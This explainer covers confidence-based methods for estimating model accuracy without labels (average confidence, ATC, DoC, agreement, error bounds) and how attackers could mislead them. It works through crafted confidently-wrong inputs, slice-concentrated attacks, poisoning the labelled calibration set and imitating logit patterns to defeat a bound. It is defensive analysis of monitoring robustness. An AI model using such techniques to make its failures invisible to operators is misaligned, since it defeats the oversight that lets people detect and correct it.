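# Confident errors under attack: how adversarial inputs can mislead accuracy estimates made without labels

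## How accuracy is estimated from confidence, without labels

Label-free accuracy estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model is right on a set of inputs without knowing the right answers. People who run models in production want these estimates because checking answers by hand is slow and expensive. For example, an operator might run a language-model assistant that answers 8,000 customer questions a day, with nobody checking the answers. The operator would still like a figure every evening, such as 84% correct, that drops on the day the assistant starts getting more answers wrong.

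In many deployments the correct answers arrive only after a long delay, or never, as Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) note in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. Operators used to monitor the inputs instead and treat any change as a warning, but inputs can change a lot without hurting accuracy, and the false alarms lead to needless retraining. The alternative is to estimate accuracy directly, usually from confidence, a number attached to each answer that should reflect how likely the answer is to be right.

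### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier's ordinary output includes a measure of confidence. The last layer produces a probability for every possible class, and the largest of these serves as the confidence in the prediction. Some methods use entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it.

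A language model writes free text, so its confidence can't be read from probabilities over a short list of classes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the three common substitutes: token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and the model's stated confidence.

Token probabilities are the closest equivalent to the classifier's score. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but long answers would then score low merely because of their length. To avoid this, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Their experiment shows that this score can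 vary with context even when the answer doesn't change. Using five open models and four question-answering datasets, they held each answer fixed and measured its score in different contexts. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, although the answers and their accuracy were the same in both cases.

Self-consistency, or agreement among repeated samples, can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. The operator asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and uses the share of runs that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 45 runs out of 50 answer "Lisbon", the confidence is 0.9. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. In all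 twelve comparisons, the majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the rank correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.59. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that self-consistency, though not a probability of correctness, tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

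Stated confidence takes the least computation to obtain, since the prompt just asks the model to write a number next to its answer. Its quality varies widely between models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stronger models do much better. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions and measured the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). Stated confidence scored 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, while agreement with three extra samples scored 0.790 and 0.765. These figures are rough because each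 model made fewer than ten errors.

### Calibration

A good AUROC means that confidence puts answers in a useful order. An operator who wants "84% correct" needs more than an order, because the numbers themselves have to mean something. That property is calibration: of the answers given with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are right. In symbols, with $c$ for the confidence,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

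A confidence measure can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports a test on the question set MKQA in which the likelihood of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.80 but was very poorly calibrated. In the trivia test, DeepSeek also rated its answers in a follow-up call, where it was shown its own answer and estimated the probability that the answer was true. These ratings ranked answers well (AUROC 0.920), but their mean was 0.776 when 90.9% of the answers were right.

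The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(S_b) - \text{conf}(S_b)\bigr|,$$

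where $S_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$. Computing it takes labels, which is awkward for an operator who has none for today's traffic. What the operator usually has is an older labelled set, on which the confidences can be rescaled until they fit. A common recipe is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. Whether the fit survives on new data is a separate matter.

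A model can also be calibrated on a dataset overall but miscalibrated on a slice of it, such as one topic or one day's questions. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds that, with medical images, a single correction for all classes left larger estimation errors on the rare ones. It proposes a separate correction for each class.

### Average confidence and the difference of confidences

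If confidence is calibrated, accuracy estimation is almost trivial. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with confidence 0.95 and 400 with confidence 0.60. Calibration implies that about 570 of the first group and 240 of the second are right, 810 in all. The mean confidence is 0.81, the same figure. Average confidence (AC) is the estimator that simply reports this mean:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i .$$

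Kivimäki and colleagues prove that AC is unbiased when the model is calibrated on the data at hand, and that it converges to the true accuracy as the number of answers grows. If answers are also right or wrong independently of one another, we can calculate an error bar from their confidences. For 500 answers, each with confidence 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%.

Without calibration, average confidence (AC) is not guaranteed to match accuracy. Its error is the signed average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin, while the ECE averages their absolute sizes, so the error of AC can't exceed the ECE. It is smaller when overconfidence in some bins cancels underconfidence in others, but often there is little to cancel. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) describes a system that pools the answers of several language models and computes a probability for the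 pooled answer. The mean probability was 0.991 and the accuracy was 76.9%, so AC would have been 22 points too high. The ECE was almost the same, at 0.223, so nearly all the gaps were in the direction of overconfidence.

Overconfidence of this sort is common in neural networks, and it suggests an obvious repair. If the operator knows from labelled data that the model overstates its accuracy by ten points, why not take ten points off? That is the idea of the difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. It starts from the known accuracy on a labelled source set $S$ and adds the change in mean confidence between that set and the new target set $T$:

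$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{DoC}} = \text{acc}_S + (\text{AC}_T - \text{AC}_S).$$

Suppose a model was 80% accurate on the labelled set with a mean confidence of 0.90, and its mean confidence on today's questions is 0.85. Average confidence (AC) gives an accuracy estimate of 85%. Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the 10 points of overconfidence measured on the labelled set, which gives 75%. The DoC estimate is exact if the model is equally overconfident on both sets. If the overconfidence has shrunk, DoC is still closer than AC as long as more than half of it remains.

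Guillory and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied to other kinds of images, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. They measured the quality of the estimates by mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between estimated and true accuracy. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an MAE of 23 percentage points. AC reduced this to 9.2, and the simple correction above reduced it to 7.2. A more elaborate version reached 5.0 by learning from artificially corrupted images how much accuracy falls when confidence falls by a given amount.

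### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) drops the averaging. It counts how many answers clear a bar. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, and the whole method fits in two lines. On the labelled source set, choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of answers with confidence below $t$ equals the share of answers that are wrong:

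$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \mathbf{1}[c_i < t] = 1 - \text{acc}_S .$$

Then, on the $m$ unlabelled answers of the target set, report the share at or above the same threshold:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{ATC}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in T} \mathbf{1}[c_j \ge t].$$

For example, suppose an operator has 1,000 labelled answers, of which 800 are correct. The error rate is 20%, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 200th lowest confidence, where 20% of the confidences fall below it. Suppose this threshold is 0.62. The next day, the operator collects 1,000 unlabelled answers, and 700 of them have a confidence of 0.62 or more. The estimated accuracy is therefore 70%, ten points lower than on the labelled set.

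The 800 labelled answers above the line need not be the 800 correct ones. For example, 60 of them might be wrong, while 60 of the 200 below the line are right. These mistakes cancel, so the count is still correct. ATC therefore doesn't identify which answers are right. Its estimate will be accurate on the new data if there are again about as many wrong answers above the line as right answers below it.

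This gives ATC a practical advantage over AC. ATC considers only which side of the threshold each answer falls on, so its estimate isn't affected if a model overstates all its confidences in the same way. If 0.7 always comes out as 0.9, the threshold rises with the other scores. Garg and colleagues tried two scores, top-class probability and negative entropy, and negative entropy usually did slightly better.

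### Agreement between models

Confidence can also come from comparing models. One method trains two networks on the same data, changing only the random choices made in training, and counts how often they disagree on new inputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that the expected disagreement equals the expected error rate if the ensemble of all such networks is calibrated in a suitable sense. Two networks that differ on 12% of inputs would then each be wrong on about 12%. Kirsch and Gal (2022) replied in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an operator most needs the estimate, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

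Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement that does not lean on calibration. They collected hundreds of trained networks and more than 20 benchmarks on which the data had shifted. For each pair of networks they plotted the agreement on the original data against the agreement on the shifted data, after stretching both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. On many benchmarks the points fell on a straight line. The accuracies of the single networks fell on a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreement line needs no labels from the shifted data, so an operator can fit it and read accuracy off it:

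$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + b .$$

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of a standard set of small images, the agreement line had slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. For a network with 90% accuracy on the original images, this line gives an estimate of 81.4% on the new ones, while the line through the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

Where the accuracies did not line up, as with tissue images from different hospitals, neither did the agreements. This is the method's most attractive feature, because the operator gets a warning without needing labels. The method needs a collection of models, although Baek and colleagues also got usable results from snapshots of one network saved during training. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, not for random forests or several other older model types.

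For a language model, the operator can use several different models, or repeated runs of one model, instead of the collection of networks. Estimators built for language models extend this approach and have their own tests.

### Why the methods spread

These estimators need only a model, one labelled set from the past, and the model's confidences on today's inputs. ATC in particular needs no second model or regression. Garg and colleagues reported in 2022 that it estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier methods on a broad set of shifts in images and text. A few of their results, all after temperature scaling and with the entropy version of ATC, show the spread.

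| Shift | AC | DoC | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animal photographs, subgroups absent from training | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

*MAE in percentage points; lower is better.*

The last row matters as much as the second. When the new photographs showed kinds of animal absent from the network's training data, ATC still had the lowest error of any method, but that error averaged more than eleven points. The Amazon row is odd because two-model disagreement does far worse there than plain AC. A plausible reason is that both copies started from the same pretrained language model and so shared many of their mistakes.

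ATC has done less well in later comparisons. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated monitoring with batches of 500 predictions from seven classifiers, none of them a neural network, and calibrated the confidences beforehand. In the simpler of two scenarios, AC was off by 1.3 points on average and ATC by 4.9. In the harder one, the errors were 4.2 and 12.6. ATC did poorly partly because some classifiers' confidences take only a few distinct values, so no threshold fits well. The error of calibrated AC had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the calibration error in both scenarios. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) examined a related task, ranking models by their estimated accuracy. The rank correlation between ATC's estimates and true accuracy was 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.55 on WILDS, a collection of distribution shifts from real applications. DoC's correlation fell by about as much.

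Despite all this, the simple estimators are still in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares its new method against AC, DoC and ATC as baselines.

### The assumption they share

All of these estimators build on the observation that classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong than when they are right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) turned this observation into a detection method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that the top-class probability is misleading on its own, because its average can also be high for wrong predictions.

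The estimators need only a tendency for confident answers to be right more often, but that tendency must hold on the new data much as it did on the old. A wrong answer can lower the estimate only if it has low confidence or causes disagreement. A confident wrong answer that causes no disagreement counts as right, or nearly so. Ordinary changes in conditions can weaken the tendency even without an attack. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes how a relation between confidence and error fitted on one set of radar echoes may not hold in later conditions, making AC and ATC inaccurate. Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift.

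The link between confidence and accuracy can break by accident, but the failures can be worse when inputs are written or selected to fool models. Someone who wants the assistant to fail may write inputs that produce wrong answers with high confidence. A set of questions may have the same effect with no attacker present, if people kept those questions because models get them wrong. In either case, can the operator's evening estimate stay at 84% while the true accuracy falls?

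## What confident errors do to the estimate, and what theory can guarantee

An attacker who controls only a modest share of the traffic can mislead an accuracy estimate. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of its answers right, and an attacker makes one input in ten produce a confident wrong answer. True accuracy falls to 72%, but the average confidence (AC) estimate rises to 81.7%, slightly higher than it would be without the attack. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whatever method the attacker used. Whether a better estimator could avoid the error is less clear, and most of the theory is discouraging.

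### What an attacker may want and control

An attacker may want a high estimate that hides failures. For example, a fraudster who tricks an assistant into approving bad refund claims can keep profiting for as long as the accuracy estimate looks normal. Other attackers may want a low estimate while the model is working well. A competitor or a vandal might hope that the operator withdraws the model, pays for needless retraining, or gets so used to false alarms that they miss a real one. Plenty of attackers won't know that an estimate exists and just want the model to give a wrong answer, but the effect on the estimate is the same.

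Attackers also differ in what they can reach. Anyone with an account can send crafted inputs, which are written or altered to change the model's answer or its confidence, but this attacker controls only a share of the traffic. Someone who can edit a document the model reads, such as a web page or a help article, can spoil the answers to other people's ordinary questions. Someone who can tamper with the training data, or with the labelled set the operator uses to fit a threshold, can distort the estimate before any crafted input arrives.

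Attackers can mislead other monitoring systems too. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (2021), a survey, describes attacks on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag the rest. Some retrain regularly to keep up with current traffic. Researchers showed that an attacker could slowly feed such a detector useless data until it missed more attacks, a technique they called "Boiling Frog". Another kind of detector was not secure once an attacker controlled 5 to 15% of the traffic. These detectors don't estimate accuracy, but that range suggests 10% is a reasonable share to use in examples.

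At least one paper proposing such an estimator, *Aries* (2022), acknowledges the problem. *Aries* estimates accuracy from how far inputs lie from a classifier's decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes. It notes that a strong attack could push inputs towards or away from the boundary, making the learned relation between distance and accuracy useless. It calls attacks a common concern for all methods of this kind, and defence an open problem.

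### The arithmetic of a confident error

Call the attacker's share of the traffic $q$. On that share, the model has mean confidence $c$ and accuracy $a$. Assume that the model is calibrated on the rest, so that its mean confidence and its accuracy there are the same number, $\alpha$. Then

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{AC}} = (1-q)\,\alpha + q\,c, \qquad \text{acc} = (1-q)\,\alpha + q\,a,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives the error of the estimate:

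$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{AC}} - \text{acc} = q\,(c - a).$$

In the opening example, $\alpha$ is 0.80, $q$ is 0.10, $c$ is 0.97 and $a$ is 0. The true accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.80 = 0.72$. The AC estimate is $0.72 + 0.1 \times 0.97 = 0.817$, which is 9.7 points too high.

Wrong answers given with ordinary confidence are enough for the attack to work. AC stays at exactly 80% if the crafted inputs get a mean confidence of 0.80, the model's usual average, and rises if they get more. A calibrated model is wrong on a fifth of the answers it gives with 0.80 confidence, so one such error is unremarkable, but 800 of them in a day of 8,000 questions make the estimate misleading.

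Average thresholded confidence (ATC) follows the same pattern, except that it replaces $c$ with the share of crafted inputs that score above its threshold. If all of them do, the ATC estimate is $0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82$. The table shows results for other confidence levels, using a threshold of 0.62. In every row but the first, the attacker controls 10% of the traffic.

| Answers to the crafted inputs | True accuracy | AC | ATC |
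|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong, confidence 0.97 | 72% | 81.7% | 82% |
| Wrong, confidence 0.65 | 72% | 78.5% | 82% |
| Wrong, confidence 0.40 | 72% | 76% | 72% |
| Right, confidence 0.40 | 82% | 76% | 72% |

ATC correctly counts wrong answers below the threshold as errors, while AC adds each one's confidence to its accuracy estimate. But an attacker who pushes wrong answers just over the threshold raises ATC's estimate as much as one who pushes them to near certainty. When the wrong answers have a confidence of 0.65, AC's estimate moves in the right direction, falling by 1.5 points, while ATC's rises by two.

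The last row shows a false alarm. The attacker sends easy questions in a confusing form, and the model answers them correctly but with low confidence. True accuracy rises to 82%, but the AC estimate falls to 76% and the ATC estimate to 72%. An operator using ATC with an alarm set at 75% would investigate a model that was doing better than usual.

The difference of confidences (DoC) helps only a little. If the model overstates its accuracy by $b$ on ordinary inputs, DoC subtracts $b$ from the confidence of every answer, crafted or not, so its error is $q(c - a - b)$. When $b$ is ten points, the error in the main example is 8.7 points instead of 9.7.

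For an estimate based on the agreement of two models, $c$ becomes the share of crafted inputs on which the two models give the same answer. If their disagreement rate on ordinary inputs matches the error rate there, the estimate is 82% when both models give the same wrong answer to every crafted input. If the attack fools only one model, the two disagree on every crafted input and the estimate falls to 72%, which is the fooled model's true accuracy. Agreement therefore helps only to the extent that the attack doesn't carry over from one model to the other.

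### Error bars, slices and limits on the attacker's share

An error bar calculated from the confidences does not reveal the attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that every ordinary answer has a confidence of 0.80. On an ordinary day with 8,000 questions, the 95% interval is 80% plus or minus about 0.9 points. During the attack, it runs from about 80.9% to 82.5%, although the true accuracy is 72%. The interval is slightly narrower because an answer with 0.97 confidence counts as nearly certain in the formula.

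The same crafted inputs distort the estimate for a slice, such as one topic, far more if they are concentrated there. Suppose an attacker sends 80 crafted inputs, 1% of the day's 8,000, and gets a confident wrong answer to each. AC for the whole day is about one point too high. But if all 80 concern one topic that gets 200 questions a day, they make up 40% of that slice. True accuracy on the topic falls to 48%, while AC is 86.8%. An operator who breaks AC down by topic, normally a sensible precaution, would rank this topic above the others.

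Attackers can also hide a problem without breaking calibration. Suppose accuracy on real customers' questions drops from 80% to 75%, and an attacker adds 2,000 very easy questions to the usual 8,000. The model answers all the added questions correctly and with full confidence, so accuracy over the 10,000 questions is 80%, which AC correctly estimates. But the operator wanted to know the accuracy on customers' questions, which is still 75%.

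The formula guarantees that AC is never more than $q$ too high if the model is calibrated on the remaining traffic, because $c$ can't exceed 1 and $a$ can't be less than 0. If an operator could be sure that attackers control no more than 2% of the traffic, perhaps by limiting how many questions each account may ask, they could subtract two percentage points from AC to get a safe lower figure. This limit is hard to establish if attackers can open many accounts or edit documents that the model reads for everyone. It also has to hold separately for each slice.

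An attacker who can tamper with the labelled set is not bound by the limit. Suppose the operator fits ATC on 1,000 labelled answers, 200 of them wrong, and an attacker adds 100 more that are right but have extremely low confidence. The number of wrong answers is still 200, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 200th lowest confidence. The attacker's answers take up the lowest 100 places, so only 100 of the original answers fall below the threshold. ATC then estimates 90% accuracy on ordinary traffic whose true accuracy is 80%, even if the attacker sends nothing else.

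### Why no estimator works for every shift

The last two rows of the table have the same confidences and the same estimates, although the true accuracies are 72% and 82%. Garg and colleagues prove that an estimator can't, in general, tell such cases apart, even if it uses more than confidence, such as the inputs themselves.

Their Proposition 1 assumes that the operator knows the full distribution of inputs and labels in the source data and the full distribution of inputs in the target data, as if from unlimited samples. The only unknown is $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each true label $y$ for a given target input $x$. The proposition states that, without further assumptions, this information determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target data if and only if it also determines $p_t(y \mid x)$. Estimating a classifier's accuracy can therefore be as hard as working out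 the correct labels.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 new product reviews as positive or negative. Eighty resemble the labelled reviews, and the classifier gets 72 of those right. The other 20 use a slang word that appears nowhere in the labelled data, and the classifier calls them all negative with 0.95 confidence. Accuracy is 92% if the word is an insult, which makes those 20 answers right, and 72% if it is praise. The labelled set, the new reviews and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so any estimator must return the same number, which will be at least ten points off in one of them.

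The general proof is similar. Suppose two different labelings are both consistent with everything the operator knows. For two classes, Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first labeling makes class 1 more likely than the second does, and class 1 wherever the first makes it less likely. The classifier's error is strictly larger under the first labeling, so the operator can't determine its accuracy from the available information.

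The proof relies on a specially chosen classifier, so it doesn't show that accuracy is unknowable for every model. If the classifier had called ten of the slang reviews positive and ten negative, it would have got ten right under either meaning, and we could have known its accuracy was 82% without knowing what the word meant. An operator who isn't under attack might be lucky in this way. Such luck is less likely under attack, because the attacker looks for inputs that this particular model gets wrong.

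Assumptions about how the data changed can make the estimate accurate, but different assumptions give different estimates. One common assumption is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for a given input doesn't. Another is label shift, in which the mix of true classes changes but the inputs within each class look the same. Garg and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that, without assumptions on the classifier, no single method works under all kinds of shift, and they illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift.

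A spam filter illustrates the conflict. It marks a message as spam whenever it contains the word "offer". Half of the labelled messages are spam, and the word appears in 80% of the spam and 10% of the other messages, so the filter is right 85% of the time. The share of messages containing "offer" then rises from 45% to 66%. Under covariate shift, a message with "offer" is as likely to be spam as before, and accuracy rises to 86.5%. Under label shift, spam has grown from 50% to 80% of the mail, and accuracy falls to 82%. The unlabelled messages are not enough to determine which kind of shift occurred.

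Crafted inputs fit neither assumption well. A subtly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the right answer hasn't changed, as covariate shift requires. But covariate shift also requires that the source data contain the kinds of inputs the model now sees. The estimate reweights errors on the labelled data, so an input that is twice as common now counts twice. If an input has no counterpart in the labelled set, there is no labelled result to reweight. Kivimäki and colleagues warn that models can't be expected to give accurate confidence on such inputs, and recommend monitoring inputs for anomalies alongside any confidence-based estimate.

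### When average confidence is guaranteed to be right

The guarantee of Kivimäki and colleagues, that AC is unbiased if the model is calibrated on the target data, takes one line to prove. Calibration justifies the second equals sign:

$$E[c] = \sum_p p \cdot P(c = p) = \sum_p P(\text{correct} \mid c = p)\,P(c = p) = P(\text{correct}).$$

The result doesn't depend on the kind of shift, so it holds for attacked traffic too, as long as the model is calibrated on that traffic. To check calibration, the operator would have to take today's answers with confidence 0.9, find out how many are right, and repeat this at every other confidence level. Anyone who could do that would already know the accuracy. AC needs only the weaker condition that the gaps between confidence and accuracy cancel on average, but this is equivalent to saying that AC equals the accuracy. The operator can assume calibration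 or gather some evidence for it with a random audit of labelled answers, but can't confirm it from the unlabelled traffic.

Calibration depends on the inputs as well as the model. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 0.95 confidence, about 50 of them will be wrong. If someone then sends only those 50 questions again and the model repeats its answers, mean confidence is still 0.95 but accuracy is zero, even though neither the questions nor the model has changed. Good calibration on past data therefore doesn't protect against questions chosen because the model gets them wrong. Work on certified calibration tries to limit the damage in a narrower case, where the attacker makes small changes to an image.

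ATC's estimate is correct only if its mistakes above and below the threshold cancel out on the new data, as they did on the old. Garg and colleagues prove that they do in a small artificial problem where each input has one feature that always determines the label and another that is only correlated with it. When that correlation gets stronger or weaker, ATC still estimates accuracy correctly for any linear classifier that puts positive weight on the reliable feature. They also show that this guarantee can fail if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the new data than in the old, which an attacker who chooses the inputs can arrange. ATC can then overestimate accuracy.

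Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, explain why AC tends to overestimate accuracy in ordinary use. They treat an error estimate as a distance between the model's probabilities and some set of labels. AC uses the distance to the labels the model itself predicted. They prove that no other set of labels is closer, so AC gives the lowest error estimate that any set of labels could give.

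Their own method, confidence optimal transport (COT), instead assumes that each class is as common in the new data as in the labelled data. It estimates error from the smallest total change that would turn the model's probabilities into labels with those proportions. If the assumption holds, COT's error estimate is at least half the gap between the predicted and true class proportions, however badly calibrated the model is.

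This gives some protection against a crude attack. Suppose half of all images show cats and half show dogs, and the model normally makes no errors. An attacker then makes it label cats as dogs in 10% of the images. The predictions are now 40% cats and 60% dogs, each ten points away from the true share, so COT's error estimate must be at least 5%. But if the attacker makes the model label cats as dogs in 5% of the images and dogs as cats in another 5%, the predictions stay half cats and half dogs. The true error is still 10%, but the guaranteed minimum is zero. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of classes whose proportions one could compare.

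### The disagreement-discrepancy bound

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) sought an upper bound on the model's error instead of a best guess. An operator might prefer "at least 60% correct" to "probably 75% correct" if the first figure is almost always true. They search for the most damaging labeling of the new data that is still plausible, then calculate what the model's error would be if that labeling were true.

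Let $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ be the share of source inputs on which two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different answers, and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ the same share on the target inputs. Their disagreement discrepancy is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h').$$

Measuring this takes no labels, only the two classifiers' answers. Now treat the true labeling, $y^*$, as if it were another classifier. A model $\hat h$ disagrees with $y^*$ exactly when it is wrong, so its disagreement with $y^*$ is its error rate. The paper's lemma follows at once:

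$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) = \epsilon_S(\hat h) + \Delta(\hat h, y^*).$$

The operator can measure the source error, $\epsilon_S(\hat h)$, on old labelled data. The other term depends on the unknown true labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with a stand-in that they call a critic. They train the critic $h'$ to agree with the model on the source data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the target data. The critic is a linear classifier that works either from the network's internal features or from its logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. They then make a single assumption, that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labeling:

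$$\Delta(\hat h, y^*) \le \Delta(\hat h, h').$$

Under this assumption, the main theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(\hat h) + \hat\Delta(\hat h, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\,\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where the hats over $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ mark values measured on samples of $n_S$ source inputs and $n_T$ target inputs. The square root allows for bad luck in drawing the samples. For example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the labelled data, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of the source inputs and 30% of the target inputs. The discrepancy is 25 points. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta$ set at 0.01, the sampling term adds 4.8 points. The error is then at most 39.8%, so accuracy is at least 60.2%.

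The ceiling is guaranteed only if the assumption holds. The best critic satisfies the assumption automatically if the true labeling is one of the candidate critics. Rosenfeld and Garg cite earlier evidence that simple functions of a network's features can classify well even after large shifts, which makes it plausible that some linear critic comes close to the true labeling or is even less favorable to the model. They also argue that the worst case should not be expected, because the true labeling and the target data "are not chosen adversarially" with respect to the model. In a footnote, they add that the worst possible labeling would make test accuracy exactly 0%, which they imply does not happen in practice.

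They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with shifts such as different hospitals, later satellite photographs, new subtypes of an object, and artificial corruptions. The results below leave out models trained with a technique that makes source and target data look alike.

| Method | Share of shifts where it overstated accuracy | Average overstatement in those cases | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 90% | 11.9 | 10.9 |
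| DoC | 83% | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| COT | 74% | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| ATC | 71% | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Bound, critic on logits | 1% | 0.1 | 14.9 |
| Bound, critic on features | 0% | none | 28.1 |

*The last two columns are in percentage points.*

The bound held on 98.9% of shifts with logits and on all of them with features. The comparison is slightly unfair to the other methods, which estimate the true accuracy rather than a lower bound on it. But an unbiased estimator should be too high about half the time, and these were too high on 71 to 90% of shifts, even without an attacker. They also overestimated by more as true accuracy fell. An attack therefore inflates estimates that are usually too high already.

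An operator could try to correct this by subtracting a safety margin from the estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg fitted such margins on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. A margin meant to keep ATC from overstating accuracy on 95% of shifts did so on 94.4%, but it raised ATC's MAE to 15.0 points, about the same as the bound's. On the remaining shifts, ATC overstated accuracy by almost nine points on average, while the bound's rare overestimates were far smaller.

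### The bound when an attacker picks the inputs

Part of the argument about intent still holds under attack. A crafted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the attacker hasn't changed the true labeling. But the attacker has changed which inputs arrive, and may have selected them by watching where this particular model goes wrong, so the target data are chosen adversarially. The attacker aims for 0% accuracy on the crafted inputs.

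The bound can still hold when the argument supporting it fails. The operator trains the critic on the attacked traffic, and the bound holds if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true labeling's. In the example where accuracy drops from 80% to 72%, the true labeling has a discrepancy of 8 points, so a critic that reaches 8 points is enough. If the crafted inputs leave an unusual pattern in the logits, a linear critic may well learn to disagree with the model on those inputs, and the operator will see the guaranteed accuracy fall.

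The theorem's bound can fail when the logits of the crafted inputs have the same distribution as those of normal inputs. Any critic that works from the logits will then disagree with the model equally often on source and target data, so its discrepancy is zero. With 5,000 inputs of each kind, the formula gives an error of at most 24.8%, or an accuracy of at least 75.2%, when the true accuracy is 72%. Collecting more data makes this worse, because the sampling term shrinks and the lower bound on accuracy rises towards 80%.

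Defeating the bound in this way is still harder than fooling AC, which only requires crafted inputs with the right average confidence. To defeat the bound, the inputs must imitate the whole pattern of logits, or of internal features if the critic uses those. Features should give the critic more information, but the feature-based bound is so conservative that its MAE on ordinary shifts is 28.1 points.

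Rosenfeld and Garg describe a related failure that involves no attacker. Domain-adversarial training methods adjust a network until its features no longer show whether an input came from the source or the target data. This limits the critic, because if a critic has discrepancy $\Delta$, checking whether it agrees with the model distinguishes source inputs from target inputs with accuracy $(1 + \Delta)/2$. So if no classifier using the features can distinguish them with more than 55% accuracy, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points. With networks trained this way, the logit-based bound held on only 75% of shifts, and it overstated accuracy by an average of 4.8 points when it failed. Inputs crafted to look ordinary would limit the critic in the same way, even without this kind of training.

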